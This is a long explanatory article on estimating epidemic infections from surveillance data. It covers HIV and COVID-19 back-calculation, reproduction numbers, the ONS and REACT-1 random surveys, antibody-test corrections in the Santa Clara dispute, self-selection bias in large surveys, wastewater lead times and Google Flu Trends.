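Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1993), in *Backcalculation of HIV Infection Rates*, tried to estimate changes in the incubation period from the AIDS counts themselves, with few assumptions about the form of those changes. In a published comment, Carlin and Gelman argued for using more outside evidence. Bacchetti and colleagues had suggested that modelling the effects of treatment ran against the original spirit of back-calculation. Carlin and Gelman replied that the method had avoided such modelling only by making strong assumptions that nobody could check. They proposed giving each plausible incubation distribution a probability and averaging the results, though they conceded that the AIDS data might provide little evidence for choosing among the distributions. This approach includes the uncertainty in the final estimate without removing it.

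They were also puzzled that the published margins of error were so small for the latest years, since a jump in infections in the last year or two would barely change the AIDS counts. Where the data contain no information, the smoothing assumption determines the estimate. Another comment in the same discussion described how this affects different methods. If estimated infections rose from 100 to 120 between the last two years that the data can resolve, a penalty on the logarithmic scale continues the exponential growth and gives about 207 three years later. A penalty on the ordinary scale continues the straight line to 180. The early models, which held the rate constant over a final interval of perhaps four years, stay at 120.

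### HIV tests and CD4 counts

The obvious remedy was to use an event that occurs sooner after infection. *Estimating HIV incidence using dates of both HIV and AIDS diagnoses* (Cui and Becker, 2000) used the date of each person's first positive HIV test or AIDS diagnosis, whichever came first. Someone infected two years ago is unlikely to have AIDS but may well have taken an HIV test, so on Australian data this method gave much more precise estimates for recent years than using AIDS diagnoses alone.

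The delay between infection and diagnosis depends on behaviour as well as biology. If a campaign persuades more people to get tested, HIV diagnoses rise even when infections don't, and an analyst who assumes testing habits haven't changed will mistake the rise for an outbreak. CD4 counts can help distinguish old infections from recent ones. An untreated patient's count usually falls over a period of years, so the lower it is at diagnosis, the older the infection probably is. A campaign that finds many people with low counts has mostly uncovered old infections. Counts vary a good deal between patients, so they are more useful for estimating how long a group has been infected than for dating one person's infection.

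Once analysts have estimated past infections, they can also estimate how many people have HIV without knowing it. If F(d) is the share of infected people who have a diagnosis within *d* years, the number without one is

$$U(t) = \sum_{s \le t} I(s)\,[1 - F(t-s)],$$

less anyone who has died or left the country. If 1,000 people caught HIV in each of the last three years, and 20, 50 and 70 per cent of them now have a diagnosis, starting with the most recent year, then 800 + 500 + 300 = 1,600 are still undiagnosed. Half of these belong to the most recent year, which is also the hardest to estimate.

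### From ten deaths a day to infections today

With deaths instead of diagnoses, the equation needs one more factor, the infection fatality rate *p*, which is the share of infected people who die:

$$D(t) = p \sum_{s \le t} I(s)\,f(t-s).$$

Suppose a country has 10 deaths a day from a disease that kills 1 per cent of those infected, always 21 days after infection. Then 10/0.01 = 1,000 people a day were catching it three weeks ago. Today's figure is 1,000 × 2^(L/D), where L is the delay from infection to death and D is the time infections take to double. That gives about 18,000 new infections a day if they double every 5 days, and 128,000 if they double every 3 days.

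The ten deaths are the only data here, and the count may still be missing late reports. The fatality rate and the delay come from other studies, and antibody surveys can check the fatality rate. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, every estimate doubles. The figures for today also assume that growth continued for three weeks after the infections that caused today's deaths. If a lockdown had stopped the growth 14 days ago, infections would have grown for only 7 of the 21 days. The present figure would be about 2,600 or 5,000 a day, with the same ten deaths today.

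As with hospital admissions, the delay also varies between patients, and here the effect is much larger. *Estimating the cumulative incidence of COVID-19 in the United States* cites a study from Wuhan in which the time from first symptoms to death averaged 20.2 days, with a standard deviation of 11.6. Under steady growth at rate *r*, today's infections are

$$I(t) = \frac{D(t)}{p\,\sum_d f(d)\,e^{-rd}},$$

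and this sum gives the greatest weight to the shortest delays. The following estimates all start from 10 deaths a day and a 1 per cent fatality rate. The middle row uses a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail, with the spread found in Wuhan.

| Delay from infection to death | New infections today, doubling every 5 days | New infections today, doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
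| Always 21 days | 18,000 | 128,000 |
| Mean 21 days, standard deviation 11.6 | 9,000 | 26,000 |
| Always 25 days | 32,000 | 320,000 |

With a realistic spread of delays, the estimate for a three-day doubling time falls by four fifths. The estimate for three weeks ago also falls, from 1,000 infections a day to about 490 with the slower growth and 200 with the faster. The simple calculation is therefore exact only if the delay never varies or infections are steady.

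Even the average delay is uncertain. *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics* gives a first-wave mean of 20.1 days from infection to death, almost the same as the Wuhan figure, which is measured from first symptoms. Symptoms take about five days to appear, so the two figures can't both be right for the same patients. If the Wuhan figure is right, the mean delay from infection is about 25 days. If every death came exactly that long after infection, the estimate for a three-day doubling time would more than double, as the last row shows. The delay can also change during an epidemic. The same paper used 18.1 days for the second wave because hospital stays had become shorter.

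### Reproduction numbers and the shifted curve

Governments often want to know whether transmission is rising or falling. The usual measure is the effective reproduction number R(t), the average number of people whom one infected person infects under current conditions. If w(s) is the share of transmissions that happen *s* days after the infecting person caught the disease, then

$$R(t) = \frac{I(t)}{\sum_{s \ge 1} I(t-s)\,w(s)}.$$

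If everyone passed the disease on after exactly five days, and infections rose from 100 to 120 in that time, R would be 1.2. A constant fatality rate cancels out of this ratio when infections are inferred from deaths, just as constant under-reporting cancels out when calculating doubling times. *Time variations in the transmissibility of pandemic influenza in Prussia, Germany* relies on this to estimate R from the deaths of 1918–19.

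The formula uses infections by date, and the easiest way to get them from deaths is to move the death curve back by the average delay. Suppose 900 people a week catch a disease until a lockdown at the start of week 5 cuts the number to 300. Of the patients who eventually appear in the data, a third appear after one week, a third after two and a third after three. The table compares the true infections with two simple reconstructions, both scaled up to allow for infections that never appear.

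| Week of infection | True infections | Counts moved back two weeks | Random delay subtracted from each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 900 | 900 | 833 |
| 4 | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| 5 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| 6 | 300 | 300 | 367 |
| 7 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Moving the counts back makes infections appear to fall in week 4, before the lockdown. A critic could conclude that the lockdown was unnecessary. The last column allows for different delays, but it spreads the fall over even more weeks, because subtracting random delays further blurs a curve that the original delay had already blurred.

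Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) compared these approaches in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, using simulated epidemics where they knew the true infections. Deconvolution recovered the peaks and valleys best, moving the curve came second and subtracting random delays did worst. The errors were larger with deaths than with cases, because the time to death varies more. Moving the curve was accurate enough when delays were short and consistent, but it left the most recent days blank. Moving deaths back three weeks, for example, gives no estimate for the last three weeks. Deconvolution did well partly because it had the correct delay distribution. Gostic and colleagues warn that if the distribution is badly wrong, all the methods misdate changes in transmission, and deconvolution can make the wrong date look precise.

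Newer methods try to produce estimates up to the present. EpiNow2, a widely used Bayesian package, models infections and the delay together, but a single fit can take an hour or more. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) introduces a faster alternative, ConvRt. It deconvolves reported cases into infections, then estimates R from those infections, with a smoothness penalty at each step. On six sets of simulated data, ConvRt matched or beat existing methods.

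For the latest days, ConvRt adds a second penalty that pulls R towards a constant value. The strength of this penalty is inversely proportional to the share of infections that should have appeared in the data by now. If only 5 per cent of the infections from four days ago should have appeared, the penalty for that day is 20 times as strong as for a day whose infections should all have appeared. The flat end of the curve therefore mostly reflects the assumption that R is constant. Because this penalty is separate from the one for general smoothness, researchers can vary it to see which recent changes in R depend on it. ConvRt still takes the delay distribution as known, as the early AIDS models did, and users have to correct for late reports themselves.

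## Measuring infection directly with random samples and antibody surveys

Nowcasting and back-calculation both start from people whom a doctor or laboratory has recorded. They are a convenience sample of people who felt ill enough to want a test, qualified for one and managed to get it. If new test centres raise the share of infections found from 20 to 40 per cent, recorded cases double even though the number of infections has not changed. A testing campaign raises HIV diagnoses in the same way.

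Officials also change what they count. The UK Health Security Agency's (UKHSA) *Weekly flu and COVID 19 graphs week 35 2026* (2026) notes two changes in England in January 2022 alone. From 11 January, people who tested positive on a rapid lateral flow test temporarily did not need a confirmatory laboratory test, and from 31 January the count included possible reinfections. Four years later, UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026) recorded 395 Covid cases in hospital settings in the last week of March, but no one can work out from that count how many people had the virus at home.

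A random sample removes the link between feeling ill and entering the data. Statisticians draw people by lot from a list of the whole population and test them whether or not they have symptoms. If a share π of the population is infected and *n* people take the test, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}}.$$

If 2 per cent of a random sample of 15,000 people are infected, the margin of error is 0.22 percentage points. The margin hardly depends on the size of the population, so a sample of 15,000 is about as precise for a whole country as for one region.

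### The ONS survey

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began its Coronavirus Infection Survey in England on 26 April 2020 and later extended it to the rest of the UK. It selected private households at random from address lists and participants in earlier surveys. A study worker visited each household, and everyone aged two or over could take part. Participants gave a nose and throat swab for a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, and some also gave blood. Visits were weekly for the first month and then monthly. Participants received a £50 voucher for enrolling and £25 for each further visit, according to *Impact of vaccination on new SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United Kingdom*.

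By October 2020 the survey aimed to test 150,000 people in England every two weeks. *Employment outcomes of people with Long Covid symptoms* reports that it enrolled more than 530,000 people from over 260,000 households in total. The households approached at the start had already answered a government survey and consented to further research, and about half of them agreed to take part. Only 12 or 13 per cent of households drawn from the address list enrolled.

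In the summer of 2022, ONS replaced the home visits with online questionnaires and posted swabs, and found minimal differences between the two methods' results. The final bulletin, ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2023), estimated that 1,493,200 people in England, or 2.66 per cent, would have tested positive in the week ending 13 March 2023. The 95 per cent interval ran from 1,347,000 to 1,651,100. The figures covered only private households, not hospitals or care homes.

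ONS published that estimate on 24 March, two weeks after the midpoint of the week it described. Random sampling corrects for bias in who gets tested, but the results still take time to produce. If infections had been doubling every week, the true figure on publication day would have been about four times the estimate.

A swab survey also measures prevalence, because a person can test positive for many days after catching the virus. When infections are steady, prevalence equals daily incidence multiplied by the average time people test positive. If that time were ten days, 1.49 million positive people would mean about 149,000 new infections a day. ONS tested the same people repeatedly, so it could also see when someone changed from negative to positive, which is more direct evidence of new infections.

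### REACT-1

Imperial College London and the polling company Ipsos ran a second random survey in England, REACT-1, in 19 rounds between 1 May 2020 and 31 March 2022. For each round they drew a new sample from the health service's patient list, which covers almost everyone, and wrote to between about 400,000 and 860,000 people aged five or over. They posted a swab kit to those who registered. Atchison, Gilby and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias*, count 14.0 million invitations, 3.4 million registrations and 2.5 million valid swabs, a response rate of 17.9 per cent. The rate was 30.5 per cent in the first round, during lockdown, and fell to 11.7 per cent in two of the 2021 rounds.

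Young people, men, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas took part in REACT-1 less often. The researchers gave underrepresented groups more weight, but this works only if the people who respond resemble the others in their group. Atchison and colleagues believe that the survey probably underestimated prevalence even after weighting, because it reached too few people from groups with low vaccination rates and many infections.

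Researchers tested ways of persuading more people to take part. An extra text message raised the share of registered people who returned their swab from 70.2 to 73.3 per cent. Payment had a much larger effect. Among people aged 18 to 22, 3.4 per cent of those invited returned a swab without payment, 8.1 per cent for a £10 voucher, 11.9 per cent for £20 and still only 18.2 per cent for £30.

### Why the surveys stopped

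The government's plan for "living with Covid", announced in February 2022, kept the ONS survey as "critical surveillance". REACT-1 finished its last round at the end of March. The ONS survey continued for another year, and by then had analysed more than 11.5 million swabs and 3 million blood tests. ONS's *FOI Ref*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the survey's direct cost as £988.5 million. That is about £86 per swab, although the money also paid for the blood tests.

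In The Independent's *Final Covid-19 data shows infections in England highest since start of year*, David Spiegelhalter, the statistician who chaired the advisory board of the ONS COVID-19 Infection Survey, called the survey "the envy of the world" and attributed the pause in data collection to its expense. UKHSA said the pause would keep surveillance "proportionate and cost effective". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction* to the news, the biostatistician Sheila Bird pointed out that the agency had thanked 500,000 participants without mentioning that they were a minority of the people invited.

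A smaller study followed in the winter of 2023/24. ONS invited about 290,000 people and reports an achieved sample of 139,453, while *Exploring findings from the Winter COVID-19 Infection Study* (Tucker, 2024) puts participation at around 125,500. Participants took a lateral flow test every four weeks. ONS published the share of people who would have tested positive on a lateral flow test, which differs from prevalence because the tests miss some infections.

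No national random-sample survey of infection appears to have been running in the UK in 2025 or 2026. UKHSA's *Participant Newsletter* (2026) reports that 750 healthcare workers gave weekly swabs and blood samples for a study called SIREN+ in the winter of 2025/26. The study gave no running estimate for the population, because it sampled only healthcare workers and UKHSA stored the swabs for later sequencing. FluSurvey, which collects weekly reports of symptoms, was still recruiting for the winter of 2026/27, but UKHSA's *Data shows almost half of people with flu-like symptoms miss work* describes its participants as volunteers. The UK government (2026) intends to keep population studies ready to start at scale in a pandemic.

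### Correcting an antibody test for its errors

The immune system makes antibodies after an infection, and they remain in the blood after the virus has gone. A blood test can therefore find people who had the disease but never took a swab test. Researchers need this information to calculate the infection fatality rate, which they must know to estimate past infections from deaths.

The test makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of people with antibodies who test positive, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of people without them who test negative. If π is the true share of people with antibodies, the share *p* who test positive consists of true and false positives:

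$$p = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, from the raw result. The denominator scales the remainder up to account for the people the test missed. When few people have had the disease, the subtraction can remove most or all of the raw result.

In April 2020 Eran Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, and 50 (1.5 per cent) were positive. The corrected estimate depends on the assumed accuracy of the test.

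| Specificity | Estimate at 80% sensitivity | Estimate at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 99.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

At 98.5 per cent specificity, a population in which nobody had ever caught the virus would also produce about 50 positive results. The test's sensitivity makes much less difference.

### The Santa Clara dispute

Bendavid's team had measured specificity on 401 samples known to contain no antibodies. Two tested positive, which gives a specificity of 99.5 per cent, but two false positives are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the false-positive rate runs from under 0.1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent, and at 1.8 per cent all 50 of the study's positives could be false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) judges the study inconclusive for this reason. It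 favours one of its two intervals for prevalence partly because common sense, rather than the test data, rules out a county with no infections.

The team responded by gathering many more specificity measurements. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) gives the new total as 3,324 samples without antibodies, of which 3,308 tested negative. The specificity was again 99.5 per cent, but the interval for the false-positive rate narrowed to roughly 0.3 to 0.8 per cent. At that rate, about 9 to 26 of the 3,330 people tested would be false positives, so probably about half or more of the 50 positives were real. This calculation pools all the samples, and the range would be wider if the test performed differently on blood from different sources.

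Critics also objected to how the team adjusted for who took part. To match the county's population, it weighted some participants more heavily, which raised the effective number of positives from 50 to 94 and the raw share from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. A few positive results in heavily weighted groups can change such a figure substantially. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) warns that weighting the results before correcting for test errors can make the estimate look more certain than it is. Its own estimate was 1.89 per cent, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.51 per cent.

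Better evidence about the test's accuracy could not correct the bias in how participants were recruited. The team recruited them through Facebook advertisements when ordinary tests were scarce, and people who suspected they had had Covid had more reason to want an antibody test. If people with antibodies were twice as likely to volunteer, a true share of 0.65 per cent would have appeared as about 1.3 per cent. Weighting by age, sex or neighbourhood does not remove this bias, because it can occur within every group. The study gives reasonable evidence that some people had caught the virus without appearing in the case count, but it is a weak basis for estimating a fatality rate, because halving the number of infections doubles the rate.

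### ENE-COVID, a random antibody survey

Spain's national survey, ENE-COVID, used a random sample. The researchers divided the country by province and municipality size, chose 1,500 census tracts with probabilities proportional to their population, and then drew 24 households at random from each. According to *Influenza Vaccination Coverage and Determinants of New Vaccinations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the sample contained 35,885 households, whose members the researchers contacted by telephone and tested in four rounds between April and November 2020. In the fourth round, 51,409 people took part.

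In Spain, 5.0 per cent of people had antibodies by a rapid test and 4.6 per cent by a laboratory immunoassay, according to *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in Barcelona and Catalonia (Spain) after the 2020 lockdown*. In Madrid and six other provinces of central Spain, more than 10 per cent did. According to *Prevalence and risk factors of SARS-CoV-2 antibody responses among healthcare workers*, about a third of the people with antibodies had had no symptoms, so testing only people with symptoms would have missed them.

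ENE-COVID's estimate depended less on the test's specificity because more people had been infected. If 5 per cent of people test positive and sensitivity is 80 per cent, the corrected estimate is 5.7 per cent at a specificity of 99.5 per cent and 4.5 per cent at 98.5 per cent. The same change in specificity reduced the Santa Clara estimate from 1.3 per cent to zero. The second type of test provided a further check, since two different tests are less likely to produce the same false positives.

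Even a perfect antibody survey describes the past. Antibodies take a week or more to appear and then fade over the following months, so the share of people who test positive is another convolution,

$$S(t) = \sum_{s \le t} i(s)\,g(t-s),$$

where i(s) is the share of the population infected in period *s* and g(d) is the share of those people who have detectable antibodies *d* periods later. Suppose 6 per cent of a population catch a virus in March and another 1 per cent in September. If a quarter of the March group have lost their detectable antibodies by November, a survey finds 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 per cent. A survey in May would have found 6 per cent. The measured share has fallen although more people have had the disease, and neither survey shows how many are infected on the day of the blood test.

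### Why a large sample can be worse than a small one

The volunteers in Santa Clara raise a general question about how large an error self-selection can cause. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out an exact answer. Let Y be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 if a person's answer is in the data and 0 if it is not. If *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, the average among those people differs from the population average by Cov(R,Y)/f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)), so

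$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between R and Y, and σ is the standard deviation of Y in the population. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N in a population of N people. For 255 million American adults, that is 0.00006.

Suppose 250,000 of those adults answer an online survey, half the population has had a vaccine, and ρ is 0.01. The middle term is about 32 and σ is 0.5, so the error is 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice, but it makes the survey's error as large as the typical error of a simple random sample of ten people.

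*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's vaccination records and found errors this large. The last column below gives the size of the simple random sample whose typical error would equal each survey's error in mid-May 2021, calculated as (σ/error)² with σ = 0.49.

| Survey | Responses per wave | Error, mid-May 2021 (percentage points) | Equivalent random sample |
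|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 | 8 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 | 12 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 | about 140 |

Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size was below 10 by April, 99.99 per cent smaller than its actual sample size, and that Household Pulse's was more than 99 per cent smaller by May. The published margins of error did not reflect these reductions. Delphi-Facebook's were too small to see on a graph. Axios-Ipsos had wider intervals, which contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

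The surveys differed in how they found people. Delphi-Facebook invited active Facebook users. Household Pulse could contact only the 81 per cent of households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access and tablets to members who lacked them at home.

Weighting explains only part of the difference. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education, and people with no education beyond high school made up 21 per cent of its weighted sample, compared with 39 per cent of adults. But Household Pulse weighted by both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the variables they had for Delphi-Facebook, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Delphi-Facebook in the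 same period.

Both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points by mid-May. A case count, by contrast, shows the trend correctly when testing finds a constant share of infections. The surveys' errors could have grown even if people's willingness to answer did not change. Early in the year, eligibility rules largely decided who was vaccinated. Later, vaccination depended more on personal choice, which may be more closely related to answering surveys.

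Small samples can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that the researchers examined also missed the CDC figure. The researchers could measure ρ only because the CDC's records gave them a nearly independent count, though that count was subject to late reports. No such count exists for current infections, so nobody can calculate ρ and subtract the error. Surveys of AI users have the same problem.

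### Rare infections, non-response and expense

A survey that invites people at random can still be biased if infected and uninfected people respond at different rates. Suppose 2 per cent of a population is infected, and 12 per cent of uninfected people return a swab but only 10 per cent of infected people do. The survey estimate would be 1.67 per cent. With 100,000 swabs the margin of error is 0.08 points, so the whole interval lies well below the true value. Sending more invitations would narrow the interval without correcting the bias. Vouchers and better recruitment can help if they bring the two response rates closer together, which is the main benefit of a higher response rate.

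Random samples are also inefficient when few people are infected. *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England* reports that ONS designed its regional samples of 15,000 to 20,000 people to give a margin of error of about 0.1 per cent at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent. At that prevalence, 15,000 swabs would yield 15 positives on average, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 8 to 23. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many swabs.

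At the start of an epidemic, the disease might have infected one person in 100,000, or about 560 people in England. Finding 15 of them would take around 1.5 million swabs. At £86 each, a single estimate would cost about £130 million. Testing sewage is a cheaper way to look for such a rare infection, because one sample can contain traces from a whole town.

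## Wastewater and symptom data as earlier signals

Many people with Covid-19 excrete traces of the virus, whether or not they feel ill or take a test. *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids*, a study of eight treatment plants in northern California, concludes that the virus should be detectable in sewage once recorded new cases exceed about one per 100,000 people. Symptom records, such as calls to a health helpline, are also available early because they don't depend on laboratory results. But estimating infections from a viral concentration or a number of calls requires a conversion, and the right conversion can change during an epidemic.

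### From infection to laboratory result

Wastewater can take up to 35 hours to reach a treatment plant. Many plants then collect small amounts over 24 hours and mix them, so that one sample represents a whole day. The sample may have to travel to a laboratory, where technicians concentrate it, extract the virus's genetic material (RNA) and measure it by PCR. Some laboratories wait for a full batch of samples. *Making waves* (Bibby, Bivins and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a result can reasonably be ready one to three days after the virus leaves the body, though some workflows take longer.

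Let I(s) be the number of people infected on day *s*, and g(d) the number of RNA copies an average infected person sheds *d* days later. If the RNA decays at rate *k* during a journey of length τ, and Q(t) litres of wastewater reach the plant that day, the concentration is

$$C(t) = \frac{e^{-k\tau}}{Q(t)} \sum_{s \le t} I(s)\,g(t-s).$$

This is the convolution used in back-calculation, with a shedding curve in place of the delay distribution.

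Suppose a wastewater treatment plant serves 100,000 people and receives 20 million litres a day. Each day 100 people catch the virus, each infected person sheds 10 billion copies in total, and a fifth of the RNA decays before reaching the plant. The concentration is then 40,000 copies per litre. If heavy rain doubles the flow, the reading drops to 20,000 with no change in infections. Many laboratories therefore divide the reading by the concentration of pepper mild mottle virus, a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers, because rain dilutes both equally.

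Shedding is harder to correct for. If each infected person sheds 5 billion copies instead of 10 billion, then 40,000 copies per litre means 200 new infections a day, not 100. The formula also implies that ten times as many infections produce ten times as much RNA. At the eight Californian plants, recorded cases rose only fourfold when RNA rose tenfold. Testing may have missed a larger share of infections at the peaks, and noise in the RNA measurements would also make the estimated rise in cases smaller.

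### Biological and operational lead

The biological lead is the time from the start of shedding to the event that clinical data record, such as the first symptom. The operational lead is how much sooner officials see the wastewater result than the clinical one. If *b* is the biological lead, *c* the time it takes to get a clinical result and *w* the time it takes to get a wastewater result, then

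$$\text{operational lead} = b + c - w.$$

Bibby and colleagues considered people who start shedding between two days before and three days after symptoms appear, and who take a clinical test as soon as they have symptoms. If clinical results take zero to three days and wastewater results take one to three, the wastewater results could arrive anywhere from four days before the clinical results (2 + 3 − 1) to six days after them (3 − 0 + 3).

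There is little direct evidence about *b*. Bibby and colleagues drew on two experiments with African green monkeys, in which only two of twelve animals shed the virus before developing a fever, each by about a day. Studies of hospital patients reveal little about shedding before symptoms because patients enroll after they fall ill. *SARS-CoV-2 RNA concentrations in wastewater foreshadow dynamics* instead inferred the shedding curve from sewage and case counts, and found an early peak, probably before symptoms. An error of two days in back-dating the cases would move that peak by about two days.

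The best-known early claim came from New Haven, Connecticut, where researchers sampled sludge almost daily from 19 March to 1 June 2020 at a treatment plant serving about 200,000 people. In a May 2020 preprint, *SARS-CoV-2 RNA concentrations in primary municipal sewage sludge as a leading indicator*, Peccia, Zulli and colleagues reported that viral RNA concentrations in the sludge ran seven days ahead of test results and three days ahead of hospital admissions. The version published in September dropped "leading indicator" from its title and gave a separate lead time for each comparison.

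| Sludge compared with | Days ahead |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by date of swab | 0–2 |
| Hospital admissions | 1–4 |
| Positive tests, by date of report | 6–8 |

Most of the original one-week lead was therefore the time Connecticut took to report its tests. Peccia and colleagues now wrote that sludge was not a leading indicator of tests counted by swab date. They had also frozen their samples before analysing them, so the table assumes a laboratory that reports on the day of sampling. With a three-day turnaround, the lead over reported tests would shrink to between 3 and 5 days, and sludge would range from one day ahead of admissions to two days behind. Medical Xpress (2020) still quoted Peccia that September saying "we're five to seven days ahead" of the testing curve, which was true only for tests counted by report date.

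### How to test a lead

Researchers often measure how far one signal leads another by shifting one curve in time and choosing the shift with the highest correlation. Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021) collected eight early estimates of the lead for Covid, which ranged from 0 to 14 days. The longest came from comparing the curves by eye. In Boston's data, they found that many shifts fitted almost equally well.

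During steady growth, every shift fits. If the concentration is x(t) = Ae^(rt), then

$$x(t-L) = e^{-rL}\,x(t),$$

so moving the curve by any *L* only multiplies it by a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. The data reveal *L* only where growth speeds up, slows or reverses, and a year may contain just three or four such turning points. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of Respiratory Viruses in the SARS-CoV-2 Post-Pandemic Period in Mexico* found the highest correlation between the Covid virus in sewage and children's hospital admissions at a lag of 12 weeks. Covid does not take that long to put a child in hospital. The result more likely comes from trying many lags on one year of data.

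To test whether a signal gives early warning, analysts use one period to estimate its lag relative to clinical data and the conversion between the two, then apply both unchanged to a later period. They need to check turning points separately and compare the forecast with one that uses only clinical data. In New York State, adding wastewater data to a model of hospital admissions raised its accuracy by 15 per cent over clinical cases alone, according to *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations*.

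The test should also use the data vintage of the time, meaning the version of each statistic that officials had then. *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* reviewed the weekly national reports. In September 2022 these described infections as flat or slightly falling, and then as stable, while wastewater data already showed the start of the autumn wave. However, the wastewater data gave no early sign of a decline, and they often fluctuated for no clear reason, so officials could not tell in real time whether a higher weekly value was a real increase.

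A larger evaluation found that wastewater did not reliably lead clinical data for influenza. In *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses*, Burnor, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared 6,715 wastewater samples from 18 Californian plants with clinical data from July 2022 to March 2024. They shifted the two series relative to each other by up to 35 days in either direction and kept every shift that fitted nearly as well as the best one. They counted a lead only if all those shifts were in the same direction.

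| Clinical data compared with wastewater | Wastewater led | Wastewater lagged | No clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A: positive tests, 18 plants | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Influenza A: share of tests positive, 10 counties | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Influenza: hospital admissions, 8 counties | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| RSV: share of tests positive, 9 counties | 0 | 9 | 0 |

In Contra Costa County, wastewater readings from one treatment plant ran 3 to 11 days ahead of positive tests, while those from another ran 1 to 5 days behind. RSV, a virus that mainly endangers infants and old people, may have appeared late in sewage because babies in nappies add little to sewage and seem to catch the virus first. Burnor and colleagues dated the wastewater and test data by when the samples were collected, so the comparison leaves out differences in how long results took to arrive.

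Results for Covid are more favourable. Schenk, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater*, found that concentrations at 189 plants preceded hospital admissions by 2 to 12 days. But a lead measured for one virus or city does not reliably apply to another. In Marseille, influenza in sewage did precede diagnoses by nine or ten days, according to *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus*.

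Olesen and colleagues, who worked for the wastewater-testing company Biobot Analytics, suspected that wastewater data is more useful as an independent check on case counts than as a few days' early warning. Wider testing may explain a rise in recorded cases if the amount of virus in sewage stays level. If the amount of virus rises but recorded cases do not, testing is probably missing infections.

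### Rare diseases and the cost of watching for them

Wastewater has given the longest lead times for diseases that are normally absent, because any trace of the virus is significant. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* reports that sewage in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive for measles in August 2025, about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Neither patient knew of any exposure, and health officials found five more cases by tracing contacts. Oregon researchers found measles in sewage collected about ten weeks before the first reported cases in a community that rarely seeks medical care, but they tested the stored samples too late to give a warning.

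The CDC started the US National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) puts federal investment in it from 2021 to 2024 at more than $500 million, and estimates that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like Covid. By January 2026 the national system covered more than 1,300 sites serving 147 million people, and the Trump administration had proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Most state programmes depend entirely on federal money. Colorado's has funding through 2029, but its manager said other states needed the federal money to get through the next year.

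European monitoring periods have varied by location. Norway's pilot ran from June 2022 to March 2023, while the Marseille series runs from January 2021 to October 2024.

### Symptoms and Google Flu Trends

Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms before anyone has a diagnosis, using emergency visits, helpline calls or internet searches. The counts can be complete within a day, so there is little right truncation to correct. But many illnesses share symptoms. Suppose 200 of 1,000 daily calls about fever and cough come from people with influenza. Calls would rise to 1,200 if influenza doubled, but also if a cold virus added 200 callers. A fast signal can even make an estimate worse. In *An application of nowcasting methods*, symptom reports more than doubled the norovirus forecast's error score.

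Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Its estimates were about a day old, while the CDC's figures took a week or two. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues built the model from about 50 million common queries, measuring how closely each one followed the CDC's figures in nine regions, as Doornik (2009) describes. With so many queries, some will fit by luck, and even if only one unrelated query in a million did, there would be about 50 of them. Searches for other winter activities also fit, because flu is seasonal.

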